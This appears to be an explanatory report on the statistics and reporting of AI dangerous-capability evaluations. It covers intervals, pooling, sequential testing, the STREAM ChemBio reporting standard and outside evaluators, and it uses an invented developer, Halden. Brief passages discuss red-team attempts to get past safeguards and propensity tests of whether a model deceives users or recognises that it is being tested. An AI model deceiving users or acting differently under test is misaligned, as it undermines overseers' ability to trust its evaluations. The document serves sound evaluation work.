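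Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, does not solve this problem. If a model always gives its more likely answer to a true-or-false question, it will be right every time or wrong every time on that question. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

Repeated runs are enough by themselves only if the testers care about just these questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on similar questions in general "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work. Halden wants to measure skill at troubleshooting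 virology experiments, not just performance on 200 particular questions, so it needs the wider interval for generalized accuracy.

### Questions that share a source

The formulas so far assume that questions are independent. If a model misunderstands a laboratory procedure, it may well get all five LabFix questions about that procedure wrong, so the five provide less information than five unrelated questions. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for such groups. On DROP, a test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

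A planner can estimate the effect with a formula from survey sampling. If each source supplies *m* questions, and the results on two questions from the same source have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With five questions per procedure and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2. Halden's 200 questions would then give about as much precision as 91 independent ones, and H-4's interval would be about ±10 points instead of ±7. To match the precision of 191 independent questions, Halden would need about 420.

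Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary when test problems share a source. The mathematics benchmark in the study makes many versions of each problem from a template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only 10 templates. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Coding tasks from the same software project were much less alike than math problems from the same template, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random.

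Clustered methods are less reliable when there are few sources, because the data hardly show how much sources differ. Qiu proposes estimating the correlation from a pilot or from other models' earlier results, and widening the interval accordingly. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for average scores, but coverage fell as low as 76% when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Testers interested in a model's best attempt, as they might be for a weapons-related task, should therefore be wary of using an interval designed for the mean.

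### Comparing two models

A developer may want to say that a new model is no more capable than one it has already released. If both models answer the same questions, the testers should analyse the difference on each question, because models tend to find the same questions hard and much of that difficulty cancels out:

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

The last term, the covariance, is large when the two models succeed and fail on the same questions.

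Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions. This figure is optimistic because the example assumes no within-item variance. If each model answers each question once and has a within-item variance of 1/6, as in the earlier example, the same formula gives about 3,900. Under those assumptions, a test with 322 questions, the size of the Virology Capabilities Test, could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more. This supports Anthropic's view that the three- and four-point changes after its software update were not meaningful.

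Extra runs help more when comparing two models than when testing one against a threshold. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If testers compare only average scores, two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable. Comparing the models question by question, known as pairing, reduces this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. Pairing cancels most of the variation between questions, so most of what remains is variation between runs, which averaging removes.

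Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. A small test will nearly always let a developer write that a model "shows no significant increase in capability". Luettgau and colleagues suggest calling two models equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, but this has the same weakness, because ten questions give an interval so wide that many quite different models would fit inside it. A sounder plan would set the largest increase the developer would tolerate, say five points, and require the whole interval for the difference to be below it.

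### Small tests and rare failures

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Miller recommends this interval for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that specialised tests are often too small for it. They simulated thousands of small tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often still.

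They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works better for small samples and extreme scores. The table compares the usual interval with Wilson's.

| Result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 112 right out of 200 | 49% to 63% | 49% to 63% |
| 19 right out of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 0 failures in 60 trials | 0% to 0% | 0% to 6% |

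For H-4, the choice of method makes no practical difference. For the 20-question test, the usual method gives an impossible upper limit. In the last row, it implies complete certainty after 60 trials, which is a serious problem for safety tests because developers hope to see no failures in them.

Suppose that a red team makes 60 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and none succeeds. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)^60. Setting that to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

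*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

The safeguard could therefore still fail up to 4.9% of the time. When none of *n* attempts succeeds, this limit is roughly 3/*n*. With one success in the 60 attempts, it rises to 7.7%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 attempts without a success, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000, which Apollo hoped a mature science might establish, takes about 30,000.

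The 4.9% is a one-sided limit. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 6%, so testers should specify in the plan which kind they use. All these figures are valid only if the attempts are independent and resemble the attacks the safeguard will face. Sixty rewordings of one jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals) are closer to a single attempt than to 60 independent ones.

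### Borrowing strength from other tests

The AI Security Institute's answer to small samples is to analyse many tests together. In a hierarchical model, each test has its own true score, but the scores of related tests come from a common distribution. An estimate for one test then draws partly on the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. In a simple version,

estimate = *w* × (the test's own score) + (1 − *w*) × (the average of the related tests)

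where *w* = *σ*²/(*σ*² + SE²) and *σ* is the spread of true scores between tests. A large test has a small standard error, so its own score counts for nearly everything. A small test moves towards the average.

Pooling, or estimating the success rates of several tasks together, can be very effective. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) used ten trials per task to predict a measure of repeated success over 60 trials, and pooling reduced the predictions' average error from 12.0 to 4.9 points.

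In a danger test, though, pooling can weaken a warning. Suppose H-4 averages 45% on a group of biology tests but scores 75% on one of them, which has 20 questions. If true scores across the group have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the 75% has a standard error of 9.7 points, then *w* is about 0.52 and the pooled estimate is about 60%. This correction is sensible if the 75% was partly luck, but it hides much of H-4's skill if the model really is unusually good in that area. Halden should fix the pooling rule in advance and publish the unpooled score as well.

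The methods also need a prior, a statement of what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. Bowyer and colleagues use a flat prior, which treats every true score as equally likely, so the test results alone determine the interval. Luettgau and colleagues think a flat prior is often hard to defend. They prefer mildly informative priors and argue that stating a prior openly lets others criticise it. In one of their examples, the prior for the spread between subdomains corresponds to roughly 2.5 percentage points for scores near 50%. Hundreds or thousands of answers per subdomain can override such a prior, but 20 might not. In a small test, a developer could therefore influence the result through its choice of prior, which is a good reason to register the prior.

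Luettgau and colleagues criticise Miller's approach for needing too much data and giving overconfident results. Their point about data has merit, but their evidence of overconfidence is weaker. In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions, and they note that the ordinary standard error is much narrower than their 95% interval of 44% to 49%. But a standard error is always narrower than a 95% interval. The ordinary 95% interval is 44% to 50%, almost the same as theirs.

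Another difference in that example comes from the choice of measure. The average over all questions is 78% because the AI model scored 84% on the reasoning questions, which greatly outnumber the others. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, which is roughly what a plain average of the two domain scores would give. The plan has to specify whether each question or each domain counts equally, whatever statistical method it uses.

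Keller and colleagues also favour hierarchical methods, specifically generalized linear mixed models. They analysed 22 AI models on three benchmarks and got scores similar to simple averages, with narrower intervals. NIST acknowledges that the method rests on more assumptions, though testers can check some of them. The method also separates variance between runs from variance between questions, which can help in planning the next test. Models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logical fallacies, but the table results varied less between runs of the same question and more between questions. Extra runs would therefore help more with the fallacies, and extra questions more with the tables.

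Researchers also disagree about the smallest usable test. Luettgau and colleagues say their approach works with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents software that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The two positions are partly compatible, because a hierarchical model can use data from other tests. But Luettgau and colleagues' example of scarce data had 11,650 observations in total, so it does not show how the method would perform for a developer with one small test and little other data.

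For a test like LabFix, I would base the decision on the Wilson interval, widened to account for related questions, and report a hierarchical analysis alongside it. With 200 questions and a score near 50%, the choice between the usual, Wilson and flat-prior Bayesian intervals matters much less than how many procedures the questions are based on.

A Bayesian analysis states the result more directly. Luettgau and colleagues ask why, with a threshold of 25%, a score of 24.9% should count as harmless and 25.1% as risky. Assuming a flat prior and independent questions, H-4's 112 right answers give about an 88% probability that its true score is below 60%. Halden still has to decide beforehand how high that probability must be. If Halden requires 97.5%, which roughly matches its existing rule, H-4 does not pass.

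### Several tests and early looks

Running more tests makes a false result more likely. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. The usual corrections make each test stricter, but they can be limited to the main questions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of how modality and web search affect models' answers, corrected only a named group of primary tests and labelled the remaining analyses exploratory. It used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported.

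Luettgau and colleagues say that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because it estimates everything at once. Pooling does restrain extreme results, but how well depends on the model and the prior. It also does not stop anyone from trying several models and keeping the most convenient one.

The correction a safety test needs, if any, depends on the decision rule. If Halden will release H-4 only after it clears all ten tests, it needs no correction to control the risk of wrongly releasing a model that is at or above the threshold on any of them. However, this rule makes it harder for safe models to be released. A model with an 80% chance of clearing each of ten independent tests has only an 11% chance of clearing them all. Raising that to 80% would take about 390 questions per test instead of 191. If clearing any one test were enough for release, Halden would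 need a correction, and it should also choose a better rule. If a test raises the alarm only when a score is significantly *above* the threshold, a correction can do harm, because the stricter test would miss dangerous models more often.

Checking results early creates a similar problem. Suppose Halden checks the interval after every 40 questions and stops as soon as the entire interval is below 60%. With five checks, the chance of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold rises from 2.5% to about 7%. This is why METR asks in its protocol for a correction when a developer reruns its tasks.

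One solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often testers check the results and whenever they stop. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version, which spreads the 5% error rate over all possible checks. After 200 questions, its interval is about ±19 points, compared with ±7 for a single check at the end. More refined versions give narrower intervals, but *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that its easily implemented heuristic version is not valid in general.

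Since the full LabFix run costs at most $4,000, Halden should finish it. Sequential methods make more sense when a single task costs hundreds of dollars, or when testers want to stop as soon as a model is clearly dangerous. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a sequential rule for failure rates, stopping once the interval is entirely above or below the tolerated rate. If testers want only one look halfway through, they can decide in advance how to split the 2.5% error between that look and the final analysis.

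### Errors outside the interval

Many tests use an AI model to grade open-ended answers, but an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for grading errors. Arawjo warns against running statistical tests on raw AI grades, even when the grader agrees closely with people. The recommended correction, prediction-powered inference, uses a random sample of human grades to estimate the grader's bias. For example, suppose an AI grader passes 55% of 200 answers. If virologists regrade a random 50 of them and pass six more than the AI did, the grader was 12 points too strict on that sample, and the corrected score is 67%. The interval must also be wider, because the correction is based on only 50 answers. The plan should specify in advance how many answers people will regrade and how those answers will be chosen.

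No similar formula corrects for weak elicitation. Suppose that H-4 could score 65% with the best prompts and tools, but scores only 55% with Halden's setup. With 50 questions, the interval would run from about 41% to 69%, and Halden could not clear the model. With 2,000 questions, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 57%, and Halden would mistakenly clear it. Testers can measure only part of this uncertainty, by running several prompts and treating the differences in score as another source of variance.

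The interval also does not show whether LabFix measures the right thing. Miller's imaginary pool contains more questions like those in the test. If LabFix covers only failures that virologists find easy to describe in writing, so does the pool, and adding more questions from it would not cover the other failures.

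## What should the report of a finished test contain?

Readers have to check the developer's description of a test for weak elicitation and badly chosen questions, because a confidence interval doesn't reveal either problem. STREAM, the 28-item standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, lists in detail what that description should include. Developers can use it as a checklist when writing a model report, and outsiders can use it to grade the finished report.

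### Who wrote STREAM, and for which tests

Tegan McCaslin, an independent researcher, wrote the standard with seven co-authors. They include Tom Reed and Luca Righetti of the AI governance research group GovAI, and Seth Donoughe, who helped create the Virology Capabilities Test. Righetti already had a checklist for analysing reports of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. The three lead authors each built on it separately, then combined their drafts.

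They asked 23 outside experts from government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies to comment. The experts had experience with transparency standards, chemical and biological test design, or misuse research. Their advice probably made the standard more practical, but it also gave the companies a say in how outsiders would grade them. Finally, five people used a late draft to score two recent model reports, and the team reworded the items that proved unclear.

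Version 1 covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological (ChemBio) risks, mostly because McCaslin and colleagues wanted a standard that was easy to use and did not have time to cover more. Red-teaming and uplift studies use different methods, so their reports need extra items.

Each document must also meet the standard on its own. If a benchmark's paper gives human scores but the developer leaves them out of the model report, the developer gets no credit for them. Developers therefore have to copy some information, but readers get all the evidence in one place.

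### The six groups of criteria

The table lists the number of criteria in each group and the item that is probably most demanding for a developer. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point if it also contains all or most of what the last column lists.

| Group | Most demanding item | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | What a score would show | Say whether the test could give strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | Give the score ranges that would count as strong evidence, the reasons for them, and whether the testers set them before or after the run |
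| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | Check on an automated grader | Say whether the testers compared it with people, with another automated grader or with nothing, and describe any people involved | Give a statistic for the agreement and say how many answers it covers, or explain why there was no check |
| Elicitation (3) | How the testers brought out the model's abilities | Describe the prompts, the sampling of answers, and any tools, supporting software and fine-tuning | Explain how the testers designed the prompts, with examples, and give the limits on time or length, the sampling settings and the fine-tuning data |
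| Performance (3) | Results under other conditions | Say whether the testers tried major variations, and what happened | Confirm whether the report gives the most worrying score from any condition, and whether the testers checked for leaked questions |
| Baselines (5) | Conditions for the human comparison group | Give the time allowed and the resources available | Describe the incentives and the average time people spent |
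| Interpretation (5) | What would have changed the conclusion | State which results or other evidence would have led to a higher risk rating | State whether the developer had pre-registered these conditions, publicly or with a credible third party |

For the first group, the developer also has to describe who might misuse the model, how they would do it and which of the model's abilities would help them. The standard gives the example of beginners with at most a science degree and about $15,000 trying to make a dangerous pathogen.

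The developer must also print a sample question and answer. It can black out the pathogen and much of the method if readers can still see how complex the task is. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave no example from a private set of 33 questions, so readers could not tell whether the set tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Publishing one of the 33 would do little harm, because a model that had seen it would gain almost nothing on the other 32.

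Most items in the second group concern open-ended tests, which need a grader. The rest apply to every test and cover the number of questions, the answer format and the origin of the answer key. Developers also have to flag any departure from the method that a test's designers recommend. Reed and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's report on o3, which used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

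In the standard's example of a well-checked automated grader, three microbiologists regraded a random 192 of 1,920 answers, and their grades had a correlation of about 0.8 with the grader's. This check would earn full credit, but the correlation can be high even if the grader is consistently too strict, because it can still rank answers in much the same order as the experts do. If a release depends on a threshold, the report should also give the average difference between the two sets of grades.

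The elicitation example describes a generous effort by the standards of most teams. Six full-time researchers spend eight weeks on it, and the model's best answer out of five counts for each question. Halden, the invented developer, gave two engineers two weeks and up to 30 prompts. It could earn the same credit by describing this in the same detail, and readers would then have to decide whether two weeks was enough. A related item on safeguards would require Halden to disclose that its model H-4 refused 24 of the 200 LabFix questions.

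For performance, the short summary of each item is less strict than the detailed rubric at the end of the paper. Only the rubric covers whether the report includes the most worrying score and whether the testers looked for leaked questions. Including the most worrying score matters a great deal for a safety claim. In the standard's example, a model averages 47.3% under ordinary conditions and 52.6% with better supporting software. It reaches 63.7% when it also has longer time limits and the best of five answers is counted. If the rule-out threshold were 60% and the developer published only the first two results, the model would seem to fall below it.

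The same example gives a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5% for the ordinary score, based on ten runs. Single-run scores have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and half the interval's width is 5.2 points, which matches 2 × 8.2/√10. The interval therefore seems to reflect only the variation between runs and not the choice of questions, which usually matters more on a small test. McCaslin and colleagues let developers choose the measure of uncertainty, so a report can earn full credit with this narrower kind of interval.

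The baseline example describes 15 experts who had eight hours and could use the internet but not AI. They earned $200 an hour, plus bonuses of $50 to $200 for high scores, and spent an average of 7.5 minutes on each question. McCaslin and colleagues ask for these details because people who are badly paid or short of time do worse, which makes the model look more dangerous by comparison. A developer that wants to clear its model benefits from a high human score. Halden set its threshold at the novices' score, so unusually able and well-paid novices would make its model more likely to stay below the threshold, and readers should look at how Halden recruited them.

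A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison, such as the scores that a panel of eight biosecurity experts agrees would be worrying. Scores from earlier models are also acceptable, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that these comparisons can miss a gradual rise to dangerous capability, because each new model may look only slightly better than the last.

### What would have overturned the conclusion?

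A developer answers the interpretation items once for the whole set of ChemBio tests. It first states its conclusion about risk, what it did as a result, and how much weight it gave each kind of evidence. In the standard's example, an uplift study is the main evidence and a multiple-choice benchmark only supports it.

The developer then has to describe the results that would have led it to a higher risk rating. In the example, it shares its rule with two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on 15 December 2024, before it runs its tests. The model will go into a category called "Elevated Concern" if it meets at least three of these conditions:

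1. It beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
2. It raises novices' performance in an uplift study by at least 30 percentage points.
3. A red team gets past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
4. Internal testing finds a "major" increase in the threat in four or more scenarios.
5. More than half of an expert panel thinks it needs stricter safeguards before release.

After seeing an uplift of 35 points, this developer could not raise the threshold to 40 unnoticed, because the two institutes would have the original rule. Readers of the report can also criticise the rule, which has an obvious weakness. If a model raised novices' performance by 60 points and its safeguards failed 90% of the time, it could still avoid the higher rating because it met only two conditions. Someone might reasonably want either result to be enough for that rating.

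A report earns full credit for stating whether the developer registered its conditions, even if the developer did not register them. The reporting template that comes with the standard has a space for the answer "was not", and a report that truthfully gives this answer earns the same point as one that cites the agreement with two institutes. The rubric does not require a date or a copy of the registered text, although the example gives the date.

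Reed and colleagues later suggested a compromise for companies that prefer to weigh all the evidence together. Such a company would publicly register an "indicative" set of results that could signal a substantially higher risk than it expected, and could revise its interpretation as new information came in. The registration would not bind the company, but readers could compare it with the final report. If Halden had said that any score above 60% would be alarming and then released a model that scored 70%, it would at least have to explain why it had changed its mind.

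Developers also have to report how long the relevant staff had to consider the results. Any statement about this meets the minimum, and full credit requires a rough figure. In the example, testing ends by 23 December, the team discusses the results from 1 to 15 January, and the company releases the model on 25 January. McCaslin and colleagues say that some real teams have had only hours or days. A short gap makes it less likely that anyone investigated a strange result or repeated a test, though it does not prove that the conclusion is wrong.

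Another item covers notable disagreements and uncertainties. For the minimum, the developer says whether there were any. For full credit, it summarises them and describes how it handled them. In the example, three of the eight core members of the safety team object to a "Medium Risk" rating or to the reasoning behind it. One finds some observations from the uplift study more worrying than the scores. Another wants four to six more weeks of red-teaming, and the third thinks the model could cross the next threshold within three months. An outside panel backs the majority two to one. The company keeps the rating but monitors the model more closely and brings forward the next evaluation.

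A reader learns more from this account than from the rating alone, because it shows which part of the case was weakest. But it is one of the easiest items to avoid. A company that reports no notable disagreements can earn full credit by describing how it would have handled one, and outsiders are unlikely to find out if anyone objected.

For the remaining item, the developer has to predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months and what that would mean for the risk, because users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release. If the developer is releasing the model's weights, it also has to look 12 to 24 months ahead, because it cannot take them back. Full credit requires reasons for the predictions and a tentative estimate of when a model in the same family might reach an important threshold. The predictions are useful partly because readers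 can check them later.

### How a report earns its points

Each criterion is worth 1, 0.5 or 0 points. A report that lacks any part of the minimum for a criterion scores 0 on it, whatever else it includes. If Halden described its novices' pay and the time they spent on each question but did not say whether they could use the internet, it would score 0 for the conditions of its baseline.

At most 23 of the 28 criteria can apply to one test, because some of them are alternatives. Three are only for tests that people grade and three only for tests that a model grades, so at least three do not apply. Three are only for tests with a human baseline and two only for tests without one, so at least two more do not apply. None of the six grading criteria apply to a multiple-choice test, which leaves 20 criteria if it has a human baseline and 19 if it does not.

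LabFix is a multiple-choice test with a human baseline, so Halden can earn up to 20 points. Suppose Halden published only the sentence it first considered: "H-4 scored 56% on LabFix, below our rule-out threshold, so we conclude that it lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill." This would earn a full point for the average score, half a point for presenting LabFix as a test that can rule out a capability, and probably nothing else.

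Halden could report the number of questions, the format and scoring, and the uncertainty in two more sentences: "We tuned prompts on a random 50 of LabFix's 250 multiple-choice questions and scored the model on the other 200, counting refusals as wrong. We ran the test once, and the 95% interval was 49% to 63%."

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. None of the three reports from spring 2025 that Reed and colleagues examined came close to doing so. The half points give developers some credit for an incomplete effort, which is sensible because readers can do more with a partly described test than with one that the developer barely mentions.

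### Four design goals and some secrets

One of the four goals McCaslin and colleagues set before drafting the standard was to prevent superficial compliance, so they replaced vague questions with specific ones. A developer that says it developed a test "with experts" earns credit only if it also gives their qualifications and says whether anyone else reviewed the answers.

The standard is also meant to add little work. It comes with a three-page template, and many items take only a few sentences, as the LabFix example shows. But some items require planning. A developer can't report how long novices spent on a question unless someone timed them, so the developer should read the standard before the test begins.

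A third goal was for different graders to reach similar conclusions. Reed and colleagues, three of whom had helped to write STREAM, still found that grading required some subjective judgement. For most tests, two of them graded each item separately, and then all three discussed the results. They settled most disagreements by consensus and a few by majority vote. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Because grading is partly subjective, a difference of a point or two between developers probably means very little, especially if different people graded the reports.

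The other goal was to avoid forcing developers to publish dangerous or commercially sensitive details. A developer can leave out such a detail without losing credit if its report says it has shared that specific detail with an independent party and that party provides an attestation. Halden could do this with its methods for getting around H-4's refusals, since those methods would be useful to attackers.

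An attestation that the testing was good is worth more than an attestation that somebody has seen the details. McCaslin and colleagues want the former for elicitation whenever a developer can't show that the elicitation was rigorous without revealing secrets. Reed and colleagues similarly suggest that the third party publicly confirm that the elicitation followed best practice. An institute can only do that if it has staff who know what good elicitation looks like and have time to examine it.

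### Full marks for a bad test

Many criteria ask *whether* the testers did something, so a developer can earn full credit by admitting that they did not. Halden could write the following about LabFix and lose no points for any of it:

- We chose the 60% threshold after we saw the results, because it was the novices' score.
- Nobody outside the team that wrote the questions checked the answers.
- We used one plain prompt, printed below, with no tools, and did not try to improve it.
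- We did not check whether the questions had leaked into H-4's training data.
- We had not registered the results that would have raised our risk rating.
- Our safety team had one afternoon to consider the results.

If Halden also supplied the other required details, it could score 20 out of 20 for a test that nobody should rely on. McCaslin and colleagues accept that this can happen and warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. A reader of the six statements above would know to disregard Halden's conclusion.

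Readers may look only at the score. Reuel and colleagues worry about this in their own reporting system, where a developer might present complete documentation as evidence of a good evaluation. This is partly why they don't give letter grades or pass marks. STREAM's points make reports easier to compare, but they also give companies a number to advertise. Publishing the score together with the weakest answers would be safer.

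The hope is that few companies would want to publish those six statements, and that some would improve the test instead. This seems plausible, but a company could also leave the items blank and accept a lower score. Its reaction would probably depend on whether customers, regulators or journalists paid attention.

### Describing a test and describing its results

Two later projects cover parts of the problem that STREAM leaves out. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues at Meta, 2025) proposes a standard description of the test itself, independent of any model that takes it. Its questionnaire has 27 questions, some mandatory and some optional, about who made the test and why, what it measures, where its data came from, how scoring works, and how far users can trust it.

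Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards, a system released in June 2026 that combines published benchmark descriptions, test records and model information. It shows readers which details are missing and where sources disagree. Readers can choose a technical view or a plain-language summary.

| Project | What it describes | Stage | Does it ask for pre-registration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | One model's ChemBio benchmark results, as its developer reports them | After testing, in the model report | It asks whether the developer registered what would have raised its risk rating. "No" can earn full credit. |
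| Eval Factsheets, by Bordes and colleagues | A test, whichever model takes it | When its makers publish or update the test | No |
| Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues | Published results from many sources, with details of the benchmarks and models | After publication, though the underlying framework starts at the design stage | There is a field for a link, which was empty throughout the data in June 2026. |

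The makers of a benchmark could fill in a factsheet once, and every developer that used the benchmark could refer to it. This would save work, but it conflicts with STREAM's rule that the model report must contain everything. STREAM's approach is safer for a release decision because developers often change a test. A factsheet for the recommended version of the Virology Capabilities Test would have misled readers about the version in OpenAI's o3 report. Developers could keep most of the safety and still save most of the work by attaching the factsheet to the model report and listing their changes.

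Factsheets can also contain mistakes. One of the three examples from Bordes and colleagues describes MT-Bench, a test of conversation that uses GPT-4 as the judge. The sheet lists 80 questions but describes the design as a "continuous arena with periodic updates", which sounds like a different kind of test. Someone other than the person who fills in a factsheet should probably check it.

Evaluation Cards avoid much of the form-filling by collecting data automatically. In June 2026, the system held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, it lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the run. The missing settings were usually the maximum answer length and the temperature.

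The median benchmark had a completeness score of only 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields. A separate program writes the benchmark descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and the others scored 11%. Since most benchmarks had no description, the median was bound to be low, even if their makers had documented them well elsewhere.

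The system's comparisons between sources have a similar weakness. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it shows a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 from one organisation and 61.8% from another. The two organisations may have used different settings, but they may also have tested different sizes of Llama 3.2. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their method can match names incorrectly. Even so, a reader who saw only the 61.8% would have no reason to ask which model was tested.

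Some AI tests may be pre-registered even though the field for pre-registration is empty, because the system covers only what appears in published results. Reuel and colleagues want to link the system to PREP-Eval registrations once there is a working way to file them. Readers could then go from a published score to the plan behind it, which none of the three projects allows yet.

### No second version yet

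McCaslin and colleagues expected to revise STREAM as the science of evaluation matured, but as of late 2026 there appears to be no second version and no extension to other risks. In October 2025, Reed and colleagues still called version 1 the latest and described its scope as narrow. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (April 2026) recommends STREAM for chemical and biological risks only. The guide mainly covers models that companies use internally, and it suggests putting prompts, supporting software and scoring rules in a technical annex to help other developers reproduce the tests and support audits.

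Much of version 1 would suit a benchmark of hacking skills with few changes, since the items on model versions, question counts and intervals are hardly specific to biology. It would fit a propensity test less well. Readers learn little from a human baseline about how often a model should deceive its users, and a developer would need to report how realistic the test was and whether the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

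McCaslin and colleagues offer provisional advice for uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. Halden has to run such a study next, and its report would need several details that a benchmark report does not. It should explain how Halden chose the laboratory task, what it counted as a novice, how it recruited people and what size of effect the study could detect. It should also describe the safeguards on the model and the AI training that participants received. The training matters because several interviewees had seen participants use AI less than the researchers expected, so a small effect might mean only that people did not know they could show the model a photograph of their experiment.

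The report should also describe anything that went wrong in the laboratory. If one novice contaminates a shared workbench, the next person's samples may fail too, whichever group that person is in. A reader who saw only the number of successes in each group would conclude that both people lacked the skill.

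## What should outside evaluators disclose?

Readers tend to trust an outside evaluator's report more than a developer's because they assume the evaluator has nothing to gain from a good result. They can check that assumption only if the report describes the evaluator's dealings with the developer. A developer's report needs less of this disclosure because readers already know who paid for the tests and approved the text.

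Suppose Halden hires an outside evaluator, Corvane (also invented), which reports finding no sign of expert-level virology skill in H-4. Readers would want to know that Halden paid for the work and had hinted at another contract, that Corvane had the model for only four days, that Halden refused to supply a helpful-only version, and that Halden could delay publication until after the release. An honest evaluator could work under all these conditions, but they make it more likely that Corvane missed something, because of the short test and the refusal, or kept quiet about something it found, because of the money and Halden's power to delay.

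METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing the limits on what METR could publish. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

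These details help a reader decide how far to rely on METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. METR had the time and access to form a view, but outsiders can't check much of the best evidence and have to trust METR's judgement. It helps that METR published a partial disagreement with Anthropic on the same day. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

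### Why a developer might want an outsider

What a report should disclose depends partly on what the developer wanted from the evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes three functions of third-party assessments in a paper based on its members' practices. In confirmation, the evaluator checks the developer's own work by rerunning tests, reviewing methods or examining the reasoning behind conclusions. In robustness work, the evaluator applies different methods, which may include attacks on the safeguards. In supplementation, the evaluator provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

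The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model is near or past a capability threshold, when a developer introduces a new kind of safeguard, or when the subject is highly specialised or classified. For a model far from any threshold, a limited check of the developer's work may be enough. Assessors usually rerun only the results that raise concerns, such as those close to a threshold. H-4's result of 56%, against a threshold of 60%, would be an obvious one to rerun.

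On this account, the developer decides when it needs an outsider, based partly on its own tests. If weak elicitation had given H-4 a score of 40%, Halden might have concluded that it hardly needed outside help, even though an outsider could have found the mistake.

A report should also state what role the assessor played. If Halden hires a virologist to write more LabFix questions, that work is useful, but nobody should describe it as an independent check on Halden.

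### What early reports left out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., April 2025) proposed a standard format for reporting this kind of context. The researchers based it on 25 earlier papers and refined it after interviewing experts. Its three principles are that auditors justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge the limitations of their work. An audit card also covers six features of the audit. To see how often existing reports did this, the researchers scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

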